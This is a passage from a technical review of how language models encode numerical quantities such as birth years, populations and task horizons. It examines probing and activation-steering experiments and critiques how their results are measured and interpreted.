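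Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, the probes in this study predicted the distance between two years from the activation at the end of a prompt about both. They show that the model has information about the difference, but they don't locate either year on a direction. In the final layers of the larger Llama models, probes recovered the plain logarithmic distance and the centred distance about equally well, so the same activations can readily support more than one scale.

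The answer for birth years also depends on the reference year. In a logarithmic code centred on 2025, the step from 1950 to 1970 is 1.78 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1920. The ratio rises to 2.02 if the code is centred on 2010, the reference year estimated for Llama-3.1-70B.

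## Testing order by moving activations along a direction

Probes and distance measurements describe where activations lie, but not how the rest of the model responds to their positions. The simplest test of that response is to move an activation along a direction by larger and larger doses and check whether the quantity in the model's output keeps increasing. If it does, the readout g is increasing along that direction. The test reveals much less about the code f, because all the doses for one person start from the same position.

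Heinzerling and Inui define a monotonic representation as a condition on f, which requires people's activations to differ only by multiples of a single vector u, in order of birth year. Real activations cannot satisfy this exactly, since two people differ in much more than their birth years. The researchers instead add multiples of u to one person's activation and check whether the model's answers follow the order of the multiples. They use their regression and plots of held-out people as evidence that real people are also in order along u. A claim that a model uses an ordinal code needs both kinds of evidence.

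### The procedure

These are the steps of an order test, with the choices Heinzerling and Inui made at each one:

1. **Fit the direction.** They fitted a separate partial least squares (PLS) regression for each property, such as birth year, population or elevation, using 1,000 people or places. Each component of the regression is a candidate direction.
2. **Choose the layer and tokens.** They edited five layers, centred 30% of the way through the model, at up to four tokens around the end of the name. Later layers can partly undo an edit made at a single site, and the wider window counteracts this.
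3. **Set the dose range.** They took the lowest and highest positions along the component in the training data as the limits, and divided the range into 80 doses.
4. **Edit held-out items.** They applied every dose to 100 people or places that they had not used to fit the direction.
5. **Parse the output.** They added "One word answer only" to each question, so that a program could extract a number from the answer.
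6. **Score each item.** They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the doses and the answers for each item, then averaged over items.

In Llama 2 13B, the mean rank correlation was 0.90 for the year a person's career began, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is an awkward case because it wraps around at 180 degrees. Surprisingly, steering changed elevation more consistently than population or longitude, even though the regression for elevation fitted far worse than those for the other main properties, with an R² of 0.43 against at least 0.79. How well a probe fits therefore doesn't reliably predict how orderly steering will be.

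The researchers also steered along the direction for one property while asking about another. In Llama 2 13B, the mean rank correlation for these side effects was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. In Llama 2 7B the two were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Some side effects are reasonable. For example, steering along the birth-year direction also changed the answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68, which makes sense because people born later tend to die later.

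Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a generic small-to-large scale that it converts into years or metres depending on the question. A direction encoding this scale would have no unit of its own, so it would be unclear which variable its distances measure. They ask whether a shift that adds 100 years to a birth year would add 100 metres or 1,000 metres to an elevation. They cannot tell from their rank correlations, because ranking discards the size of every change.

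### What the rank correlation leaves out

Heinzerling and Inui list the answers for Karl Popper's birth year at 21 doses along each of six components, with the doses scaled to run from −1 to 1. The fifth component has the highest rank correlation, 0.98. As its dose rises from 0.1 to 1.0 in equal steps, the answer changes by 27, 0, 28, 7, 4, 0, 44, 0 and 0 years. The full positive dose adds 110 years to the birth year, while the full negative dose subtracts only 22.

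Spearman's correlation gives tied answers the average of the ranks they share. If the answers never move in the wrong direction, the result depends only on the ties:

ρ = √(1 − Σ(k³ − k)/(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of doses, k is the number of doses that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. For the fifth component the formula gives 0.98, so repeated answers fully explain why the score is below 1. The score would be the same if every 2012 in the series were replaced with 1969 or 9999.

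Counting pairs of doses gives more information. Each series below has 21 doses, which make 210 pairs. The last row shows an invented model that outputs one year at the lowest ten doses and a later year at the other eleven.

| Series | Rank correlation | Different answers | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper, fifth component | 0.98 | 8 | 183 | 27 | 0 |
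| Popper, first component | 0.91 | 10 | 175 | 19 | 16 |
| Popper, second component | 0.87 | 4 | 121 | 89 | 0 |
| Invented single jump | 0.87 | 2 | 110 | 100 | 0 |

Along the first component, strengthening the negative dose from −0.7 to −0.8 moves the answer from 1619 to 1888, 269 years in the wrong direction. This component still scores higher than the second, which never moves the answer the wrong way but has no effect at any negative dose. The single jump scores 0.87, above the mean of 0.84 for birth year, so that mean is not evidence that answers usually pass through intermediate years.

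### Uneven answers from an even code

The model's answers about Popper's birth year could be unevenly spaced even if the model spaces years evenly. Suppose each dose step of 0.1 moves the model's internal estimate of the birth year by exactly 12 years, and the readout then rounds that estimate to the nearest of six years: 1902, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 or 2012.

| Dose | Evenly spaced estimate | Llama 2's actual answer |
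|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.1 | 1914 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1926 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1938 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1950 | 1957 |
| 0.5 | 1962 | 1964 |
| 0.6 | 1974 | 1968 |
| 0.7 | 1986 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1998 | 2012 |
| 0.9 | 2010 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 2022 | 2012 |

This rule reproduces all eleven answers. It also accounts for the weak effect of negative doses. If 1882 is the earliest favoured year, the rule gives 1882 at every negative dose, which is within two years of all ten actual answers.

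The favoured years come from the answers, so the match is not evidence that Llama 2 works this way. It shows that the jumps are compatible with even spacing inside the model, but uneven spacing with a different readout would explain them equally well.

A readout can favour some answers for ordinary reasons. Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so a change in the third digit of a year moves the answer by at least a decade unless the last digit changes too. Heinzerling and Inui also suspect that the model favours numerals common in its training data. They suggest this for the population of Zittau, a German town, which the model gives as 40,000 before any edit. The first positive step raises the answer to 10 million, the second to 1.3 billion (roughly the population of China), and the fifth to 7.5 billion (roughly that of the world). They take these jumps as a sign that activation space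 "is not linear in this direction". The space may be nonlinear there, but the readout alone could also produce the jumps.

### Choices that flatter the result

Averaging can turn sudden jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose the answer for each of 100 people jumps once, by 100 years, and the doses at which the jumps occur are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a dose of 0.3, thirty people have jumped, so the mean change is 30 years, and at 0.6 it is 60 years. The mean follows a straight line even though no individual answer takes an intermediate value. Heinzerling and Inui's curves for each property are averages over 100 people or places, so we can infer little about individual answers from their smoothness. Plotting some individual curves beside the average would reveal any jumps.

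Averaging scores instead of answers avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. Spearman's correlation is undefined for an item whose answer never changes, because all its ranks are tied. An average that leaves out such items describes only those that the edit affected, so it should come with the number omitted.

Doses can also push activations beyond the range the model normally produces. Suppose positions along a component run from −1 to 1 in the training data. A dose of 1 moves an item at 0 to the edge of the range, but moves an item at 0.8 to 1.8. Heinzerling and Inui's dose range matches the natural range of positions, but they add each dose to the item's existing position, so the result can fall well outside that range. If the natural range runs from t_min to t_max, an item at position t₀ stays inside it for doses from t_min − t₀ to t_max − t₀.

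Editing several layers complicates this further. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an addition at one layer carries through to the next. If each of the five edits adds to the earlier ones, the total shift is several times the stated dose.

The model's answers can stay in order even at doses where they no longer make sense. The rank correlation is 0.98 along the direction that led the model to put Zittau's population at 7.5 billion. Results at such extreme doses support order, but we can learn little from them about how the model handles towns.

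Choosing the settings after seeing the scores also biases the results. Heinzerling and Inui selected their editing site for the highest rank correlation on birth year in Llama 2 7B, where the best region reached 0.99, and then used that site for every property and model. Popper's fifth component is likewise the best of six. Selecting the site and component on one set of people and reporting scores on another would remove this bias.

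### When any larger number counts

Zhu and colleagues, whose probes predicted the logarithms of numbers, also tested whether moving activations along a probe's direction affects a model's arithmetic. They gave Mistral-7B 1,000 addition problems with four-digit numbers. The direction was the weight vector of a probe that predicted the model's own answer, scaled to length 1. They added it to the activation with a dose of 2 in several consecutive layers as the model generated each token of its answer.

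They counted an edit as a success if the new answer was larger than the original by any amount. The best success rate was 0.73, when they edited layers 14 to 19. In one example, the model's answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515, but 6456 would also have counted as a success. An edit that only scrambled the answer might produce a larger number about half the time, so 0.73 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also tried a dose of −2, which lowered answers with a similar pattern of success across layers. This is evidence that the sign of the dose matters.

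Zhu and colleagues conclude that "linearly encoded number values are causal to model predictions". Their experiment supports a causal effect but not linear encoding. It tests only order, because they moved activations by a single amount in each direction and counted any change of the right sign as a success.

An appendix to the same paper reports an attempt to control the size of the change. The researchers chose the edit so that the probe's reading would rise by a set amount, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that adding the vector moved the activation out of the region the model can use. The edit may also have been too small. Raising the reading of a probe with weights w by δ requires moving the activation δ/|w| along w, which could be much less than 2. Because the probe reads logarithms, even a success would have been evidence about ratios between numbers rather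 than differences.

### Countries and yes-or-no questions

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, had already edited representations of places in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude, then adjusted the city's activation in small steps to move the probe's prediction toward or away from the true coordinates. They also trained a classifier to identify the city's country from the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo, the classifier became more accurate the further they moved activations toward the true coordinates, and less accurate when they moved them away.

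When the prompt asked for the country, moving the activation toward the true coordinates raised the accuracy of the model's next word by only 0.0018, while moving it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best performance. The large drop is weak evidence about order, because many kinds of damage to an activation could prevent a model from naming a city's country correctly.

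In one example from the study, the researchers moved Tokyo's activation toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but Japan remained the top choice. Anyone who recorded only the top choice would have seen no effect. Scores or probabilities can show movement in the right direction well before the answer changes.

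El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, extended the PLS method to questions such as whether one person was born before another. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added the first PLS component only at the last token of the second name and measured how often the model's yes-or-no answer changed. Edits in roughly the first half of the layers changed more answers about birth and death years than edits along random directions did. The gap was much smaller for latitude, but the model could barely answer the latitude questions even without edits, with 56% accuracy on the best prompt.

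If the direction encodes order, an edit that makes the second person's birth year later should sometimes change "no" to "yes", but never "yes" to "no". El-Shangiti and colleagues count both changes as effects, so their measure is not a full test even of order. They note that they did not explore how the results depend on the dose.

### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments measure the output more carefully but still use fairly small models. Two of the 2026 studies use Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

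*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports edits that set a specific number rather than only shifting it up or down. The researchers fitted a helix, a curve that rises steadily along one axis while circling around it, to the activations for numbers in addition problems. They then replaced a number's activation with the helix's prediction for a different number. This worked better than using a reconstruction from principal components, including in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it also worked for numbers left out of the fit. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the curve had no causal effect. An order test could use the same control by shuffling the birth years, fitting a new direction, and checking that steering along it no longer moves the answers in order.

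Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, steered the length of a model's response. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to predict how many tokens remained in an answer to a school mathematics problem, then added the probe's direction at every position while the model wrote. Because the length is counted in tokens and the model never has to state it, this test avoids the problem of favoured numerals and produces few ties. At layer 24, the mean length rose steadily from 155 tokens at a dose of −8 to 227 without steering and 283 at a dose of 8.

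These are averages over 1,319 problems, so they do not show that length rose steadily for each problem. Merzouk and colleagues also chose the layer and dose range after looking at results from three layers and doses from −12 to 12. A dose of 4 shortened answers at layer 8 instead of lengthening them, and made most answers reach the 1,024-token limit at layer 16.

The other two studies measure how far the output moves as well as in which direction. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) steered Llama 2 7B toward specific release years for 1,400 songs, films and books. Modell fitted a curve to the activations and used it to derive a different steering vector for each target year from 1950 to 2020. Modell then recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 and measured how much of that probability fell within two years of the target. Steering that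 moved the answer in the right direction but 20 years too far would pass an order test but fail this one. Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onward, and its success varied considerably with the target year.

*Pretty Linear Liars* returns to birth years in Llama-2-7B and keeps every edit within the natural range. The researchers take two people and replace the first person's position along a direction with the second person's. The model should then output the second person's birth decade. Without an edit, the mean squared difference between the model's expected decade and the second person's is 13.7, a typical error of 3.7 decades. Editing along the direction from the ridge probe that steered best reduces the typical error to 2.7 decades, and using a direction trained specifically to produce the right output reduces it to 2.5. The edits usually move the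 output toward the second person's decade, but by much less than the difference between the two people's decades.

The expected decade is an average, so it can make a jump look like gradual movement. Suppose all the probability is on the digit 2, and an edit moves half of it to the digit 8. The expected decade rises from 2 to 5, which suggests a birth in the 1950s, although the probability of a birth in that decade has not changed.

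## What the shape of a steering curve can show

A steering curve plots the model's output y against the dose α for one fixed starting value x:

y = g(f(x) + α)

Since f(x) stays fixed, the curve traces only the readout g from that position onwards. An experimenter needs assumptions that link g to f to learn about the spacing of the code f from the curve's shape.

### From the curve to the code

Two assumptions are enough. The first is that the model reports unedited values correctly, so that g(f(x)) = x. The second is that edited activations stay among natural ones, so that the rest of the model treats an activation moved to position t exactly as it treats a natural activation at t. Together they make g the inverse of f over the range of natural values. Steering from x then gives an output y whose own position is f(x) + α, which means that

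α = f(y) − f(x)

Plotting dose on the vertical axis and output on the horizontal axis therefore draws the code itself, shifted by the constant f(x). The length of the steering vector sets the unit. Because the zero and unit of an interval scale are arbitrary, the plot preserves all the information about spacing.

A straight curve, y = x + cα, implies that f(y) is y/c plus a constant, which is an affine code. An exponential curve, y = x·exp(cα), implies that f(y) is (log y)/c plus a constant, which is a logarithmic code. The three example codes for birth years introduced at the start predict the following answers for someone born in 1900, with doses scaled so that the full dose gives 1970:

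| Code | No dose | Quarter dose | Half dose | Three-quarter dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = (x − 1900)/10 | 1900 | 1917.5 | 1935 | 1952.5 | 1970 |
| t = log 119 − log(2019 − x) | 1900 | 1923.7 | 1942.6 | 1957.8 | 1970 |
| t = ((x − 1900)/10)² | 1900 | 1935 | 1949.5 | 1960.6 | 1970 |

The steering curve bends the opposite way from the code because the squared code puts later years farther apart, and each added dose of the same size therefore covers fewer years than the one before.

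As with probes, a logarithmic code is hard to tell from an even one over a narrow range. If a full dose moves the readout from 1900 to 2000, half the dose gives 1949.4 under a logarithmic code and 1950 under an even one. If a full dose moves it from 10 to 1000, half the dose gives 100 under a logarithmic code and 505 under an even one. Any smooth readout also looks straight over small doses. An exponential curve that has risen by 5% is about an eighth of one percent away from its tangent at the start. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, derives bounds in an appendix on how this local linear approximation degrades as the dose grows. It adds that such results do not imply that every attribute has a linear representation.

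Llama 2's answers about Karl Popper show why the assumptions need checking. The model answered 1929 at doses of 0.2 and 0.3, then 1957 at 0.4. If g were the inverse of f, the year 1929 would take up at least 0.1 of the direction, while the 27 years from 1930 to 1956 would share less than 0.1. Such a code is possible but implausible, so one of the assumptions is probably false.

### When unedited answers are wrong

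Suppose a model encodes numbers evenly, as t = x/10, but its readout is g(t) = 10ᵗ. Steering from 10 gives 100 at a dose of 1 and 1,000 at a dose of 2. A second model, with the code t = log₁₀ x and the same readout, produces the same curve from the same start. Their unedited answers distinguish them, because for an input of 20 the first model answers 100 and the second answers 20.

A readout can also make an uneven code look even. If the code is t = log₁₀ x and the readout is g(t) = 10 + 90(t − 1), steering from 10 raises the output by 90 for every unit of dose, so the curve is straight even though the code is logarithmic. The unedited outputs again reveal the problem, because this model outputs 190 when the input is 1,000.

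The model can be inaccurate, as long as its errors are regular. Let h(x) be the answer it gives for an unedited value x. Then g(f(x)) = h(x), and applying the inverse of h to each steered output recovers the inverse of f. In practice, an experimenter would collect the model's answers for many people without editing its activations, plot those answers against the true years, and use the plot to convert each steered answer to a year. This fails wherever h is flat, because one answer then corresponds to many years.

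Another option is to define x as the year the model expresses, as Heinzerling and Inui did. The first assumption is then true by definition, and any conclusion about spacing applies to expressed years rather than true ones.

### When the model reads edited activations differently

Correct unedited answers say nothing about the second assumption. Suppose that natural activations have two coordinates, t = log₁₀ x and s = x, and that the model computes

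y = s + 450(t − log₁₀ s)

On natural activations the bracket is zero, so every unedited answer is right. Steering along t from x = 100 gives 325 at a dose of 0.5 and 550 at a dose of 1, which is a straight line. By the argument above, the code along this direction would be affine, but it is logarithmic. If the edited activations had been natural ones, the same doses would have given 316 and 1,000. The edit changed t but not s, so the edited activation matched no natural one.

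The opposite error is also possible, because an evenly spaced code can produce a bent steering curve. Suppose two coordinates, t and u, both equal x, and the readout is t²/u. Unedited answers are again correct, and the spacing along t is even. But steering t from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 while u stays at 10 gives answers of 40, 90 and 160.

No one has found these formulas in a language model. But later layers combine many features of an activation, and an edit along one direction changes only some of them. Steering along a curved path is meant to keep the edited activation close to natural ones, though this method has its own difficulties.

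### One experiment on four response scales

A language model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, or the log-odds of one token against the other. Researchers can report the same steering experiment as log-odds, the probability of one answer, an expected value, or the number the model writes.

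The choice can affect whether the curve is straight. For example, if a prompt ends "was born in 19", the model's probabilities for the next digit might follow a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of dose might then move the centre up by one decade, but the digits stop at 9.

| Dose | Log-odds of 7 against 2 | Probability of 6 | Expected decade | Most probable digit |
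|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.5 | 0.0001 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.054 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.399 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 0.057 | 7.87 | 8 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 0.0004 | 8.79 | 9 |

The log-odds rise by 5 per unit of dose throughout. The expected decade rises in a straight line at first, then flattens as the bell curve reaches the last digit, even though the curve's centre is still moving at the same rate. The probability of a 6 rises and then falls.

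The contrast is sharper if the model puts probability on only two answers, say 1920 and 1970. If the log-odds of 1970 rise evenly from −4 to 4 over six doses, the expected year is 1920.9, 1924.2, 1935.5, 1954.5, 1965.8 and 1969.1, which is an S-shaped curve. The written answer is 1920 for the first three doses and 1970 for the last three.

Inferring the code from the curve requires y to equal x on unedited activations. The expected value and the written number can both meet that condition. Log-odds are not in years, so they need calibration first, with h(x) as the log-odds the model produces, without edits to its activations, for a person born in year x.

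Published steering experiments often show the S shape. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models steering as a shift in log-odds proportional to the dose, which makes probability an S-shaped function of the dose. On Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions for doses left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. The shift is proportional to the dose only over a limited range of doses.

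Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured a code and a steering curve in the same seven models, and the two have different shapes. The quantity was the time horizon of a task, from one day to 500 years. They trained a probe to separate short horizons from long ones and projected the average activations for ten horizons onto its direction. The positions were close to proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, with a mean R² above 0.90 in every model. This spacing could not have come from the probe's training labels, which were only "short" and "long". A logarithmic fit beat a fit based only on rank in 97.4% of cases, though by a modest margin, and the longest horizons were slightly compressed even on the logarithmic scale.

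They then steered from short towards long, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1, and recorded the probability of "long" according to a probe on the final layer. The curves were logistic (S-shaped), with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. They reached their midpoint at a coefficient of 0.33 for prompts that named the time scale and 0.47 for prompts that only hinted at it. The curves show the probability of "long" rather than a horizon, and the probe computes that probability by passing a linear score through a logistic function. The result is S-shaped whenever that score rises evenly, so the shape is not evidence that the models place middle horizons close together and extreme ones far apart.

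A control in the same study exposes an even emptier kind of curve. If researchers read the edited activation with a probe w at the layer where they made the edit, the score is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

This is a straight line for any model and any vector v, including a random one. Gupta and Shenk found that under this measurement, the results of steering along straight and curved paths differed only by rounding error. They therefore let the model continue from the edit and measured the effect at the final layer.

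### Why log-odds move in straight lines

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain these shapes in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They divide the vocabulary into groups of tokens, each standing for a concept. Every context belongs to one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. The model stores one freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, with no layers in between. They assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly.

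The steering vector v is the average h for contexts that show the target concept minus the average h for contexts that do not.

1. The steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so every logit changes linearly with the dose.
2. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax ignores, token z's entry in Wv is M(z), its average log-probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average in those without.
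3. Softmax turns a linear change in logits into multiplication. Each token's original probability is multiplied by exp(αM(z)), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.
4. The log-odds of any two tokens z and z′ therefore follow a straight line with slope M(z) − M(z′).

The probability of a single token behaves differently because all the probabilities must sum to one. The probability of z grows at a rate equal to its current value times the difference between M(z) and the current average of M. As the dose rises, probability shifts to tokens with high M, which raises the average. A typical token's probability therefore rises to a single peak, when the average reaches its M, and then falls. Only the tokens with the largest M rise throughout, and only those with the smallest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it.

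The total probability of the target concept keeps rising with the dose, because M is positive for the concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this probability follows an S-shaped curve whose dose axis may be stretched unevenly. The log-odds of a whole concept rise at a rate equal to the average M of its tokens minus the average M of all other tokens. Both averages change as probability moves between tokens, so the log-odds of a group, such as all the years in a decade, can follow a curve even when the log-odds for every pair of tokens follow a straight line.

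The bell curve in the table above is the special case where M equals the digit itself. In the simplified model, the average of M rises at a rate equal to the variance of M under the steered probabilities. If M(z) = kz, where z is the number a token stands for, the expected number rises at k times the variance of z, so the curve is straight only while that variance stays constant. For example, a model that starts with equal probability on all ten digits has an expected decade of 4.50, and equal doses could raise it to 6.05, 7.15, 7.81, 8.19 and 8.42. The curve flattens because the variance shrinks as probability concentrates on the highest digits, even though the log-odds of each digit against the one below it rise by 0.2 at every step.

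The most important consequence is that steering can move the log-odds along a straight line even when the activations encode no ordered quantity, let alone an equally spaced one. The contexts in this model belong to separate groups, with no values, no order and nothing between the groups, yet the log-odds are still straight. The first step of the derivation holds for any vector v, so a random vector would also move the log-odds of "1970" against "1920" along a straight line. The line is straight because the vector is added before a linear map, whatever the activations encode. An experimenter who finds straight log-odds should at least check whether random directions produce lines that are just as straight.

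### What normalisation does to large doses

Real transformers do not apply W directly. Each block works on a normalised copy of the activation, and a final normalisation comes just before the logits. In its simplest form, normalisation divides the activation by a multiple of its own length. Let t be the position along a steering direction of length 1, and let r be the length of the rest of the activation, which steering leaves unchanged. After normalisation, the position is proportional to

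t / √(t² + r²)

If r is 10, positions t of 5, 10, 20 and 40 become 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. The curve is nearly straight while t is small compared with r, then levels off, so going from 20 to 40 adds less than going from 5 to 10.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version for transformers that are steered at every token position. As the dose grows in either direction, the logits approach the values the model would compute from the normalised steering vector alone, which do not depend on the prompt. At a large enough dose, the model would give the same answer for a person born in 1800 as for a person born in 1950.

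A steering curve from a model that normalises its activations can't stay straight or exponential indefinitely. Normalisation should produce a plateau at high doses for any code, so a plateau there isn't evidence that the model compresses large values. Within the range of natural activations, normalisation is part of the readout g. The argument from curve to code can still hold in that range, because natural activations pass through the same normalisation and the later weights can compensate for it.

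The same theory can help researchers choose the largest dose to test. In the simplified model, cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, rises with the square of the dose near zero, so doubling a small dose should roughly quadruple the increase in error. Researchers can measure this increase on ordinary text and leave out doses at which it is large.

### Tests on eleven models

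Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models, using 12 concepts. The models ranged from a one-layer network, which they trained themselves, to Qwen3-8B. They built each steering vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, and usually added it at a middle layer.

The researchers tracked the probability of each of the eight tokens that were most probable at a dose of 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. It is harder to predict which tokens will dominate. When the researchers steered at the last layer, the dominant tokens were the ones with extreme values of M, but at intermediate layers they generally were not. The simplified model has nothing between the edit and the logits, so it makes sense that it works best at the last layer.

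To estimate concept probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose and asked another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether each text expressed the concept. The curves were "mostly sigmoidal", and in their appendix the researchers describe the prediction as partially verified, more often true than false. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. At some doses the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

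In one type of irregular curve, concept probability rose, dipped, and rose again. The researchers read the texts and found that the early rise came from words only loosely related to the concept, which the judging model had counted as examples of it. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise. The method used to score the text is part of g, so a bend in the curve may come from the scoring rather than from the steered model.

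Prediction error on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a dose of zero and levelled off at large doses. These experiments confirm the qualitative shapes that the theory predicts, but they plot probabilities and prediction error, so they do not directly test how straight the log-odds curve is in a full-sized model.

### Slopes and averages

Many steering studies reduce the curve to one number. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, scored steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Following earlier work, Braun averaged the difference between the two answers' logits over 500 questions at each of seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, then used the slope of a line fitted to those averages as the score.

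A line can be fitted to a curve of any shape. If the average logit difference equals the dose, the slope is 1. If the difference is instead −1.17 at every negative dose, zero at zero, and 1.17 at every positive dose, the fitted slope is also 1, and the line explains 86% of the variance. The slope is a reasonable way to rank datasets by how strongly they respond, but it doesn't show whether the response changes evenly with dose or switches all at once.

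A second problem is that averaging hides differences between questions. Steering moved the output in the opposite direction to the one intended on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If output changes linearly with dose on each question, the mean also changes linearly, at the average of the individual rates, even when output falls on many questions. A smooth rise in the mean therefore doesn't show that dose changes output at the same rate on every question.

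Braun traces the unreliability to the steering vector, which is an average of differences between pairs of activations. Steering worked better on datasets where those differences pointed in similar directions. The relative variation in their lengths was similar whether or not a dataset steered well. Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is often too simple to turn one behaviour into another. The evidence is a correlation from one model, and the behaviours are not quantities with a scale. The finding still matters for birth years, because the equation y = g(f(x) + α) holds only if one direction works for everyone. If the direction along which birth year increases differs from person to person, the same dose moves some people further along their own direction than others, and an average curve combines these movements. Braun also notes that a feature may stop responding beyond some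 maximum position, which would bend the curve before normalisation does.

The rate can also change with the setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered Llama-3.1-8B along one direction in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through several turns with tools. The direction reached half its effect at a dose of 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent setting, which is about 21% higher (a difference of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.27). A slope measured in one context may therefore not hold in another, so an experimenter who finds that a dose of 1 adds twenty years to a birth year under one prompt has to measure the rate again after changing the prompt.

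## Testing equal differences from several starting points

If a model's output depends only on position along a direction, a steering curve from one starting value predicts the curves from all the others. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiment, the model gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1929 at a dose of 0.3, 1957 at 0.4 and 1964 at 0.5. A person whose unedited answer is 1957 should therefore lie somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 on Popper's dose axis. Adding 0.4 should change that person's answer to 1968 or 2012, the answers on Popper's curve from 0.7 to 0.9. Any other answer would mean that something besides position affects the output.

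Interval structure means that equal distances along the direction encode equal differences in the quantity anywhere on the scale, so tests with several starting values check for it more directly than a single curve does.

### Three designs and their predictions

The *same-dose* design adds the same dose α to the activation for each of many starting values x, so the output is g(f(x) + α). The *difference-transfer* design subtracts the activation for a value a from the activation for a value b and adds the result to the activation for a third value c, so the output is g(f(c) + f(b) − f(a)). The *midpoint* design averages the activations for a and b and records the model's output value.

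The predictions below assume that the readout inverts the code, as does the argument from steering curves. Under a linear code, a fixed dose adds a fixed amount to the output, and the midpoint between a and b is their ordinary average. Under a logarithmic code, a fixed dose multiplies the output by a fixed factor, and the midpoint is the geometric mean, √(ab). A square-root code gives results between these two.

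| Test with numbers | Linear code | Square-root code | Logarithmic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that takes 10 to 20, added at 100 | 110 | 128 | 200 |
| Same dose, added at 12 | 22 | 22.8 | 24 |
| Midpoint of 10 and 1000 | 505 | 302.5 | 100 |
| Midpoint of 40 and 60 | 50 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

Difference transfer gives the same predictions as the first two rows if the transferred difference is the one between 10 and 20.

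When the quantity is a calendar year, the main alternative to a linear code is logarithmic distance from a reference year such as 2025. In *The Other Mind*, this code fitted some models' similarity ratings best. Under it, a fixed dose shrinks the distance to 2025 by a fixed factor. A dose that moves 1900 to 1950 shrinks that distance from 125 years to 75, a factor of 0.6. Starting from 1950, the same dose shrinks it from 75 years to 45, which gives 1980.

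| Test with years | Linear code | Log of calendar year | Log distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that takes 1900 to 1950, added at 1950 | 2000 | 2001.3 | 1980 |
| Dose that takes 1900 to 1910, added at 1950 | 1960 | 1960.3 | 1956 |
| Midpoint of 1900 and 2000 | 1950 | 1949.4 | 1969.1 |
| Midpoint of 1900 and 1920 | 1910 | 1910.0 | 1910.4 |

How well a test can distinguish a linear code from a rival depends on the rival and the range of values tested. As with probes, twentieth-century years cannot distinguish a linear code from one based on the log of the calendar year. Older dates would easily distinguish them, because a dose that moves the year 100 to 200 would move the year 1000 to 1100 under the linear code and to 2000 under the log code. Over the twentieth century, large doses can distinguish a linear code from one based on the log of the distance from 2025, but small doses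 barely can.

With numbers too, a small dose can make a logarithmic code look linear, much as AlQuabeh and colleagues say a narrow range does. A dose that raises 10 to 11 would raise 100 to 101 under a linear code and to 110 under a logarithmic one. Yuchi and colleagues' probe had a median error of 19% on numbers in scientific papers, and errors that large would hide the difference between 101 and 110 in any single answer.

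### One dose at many starting values

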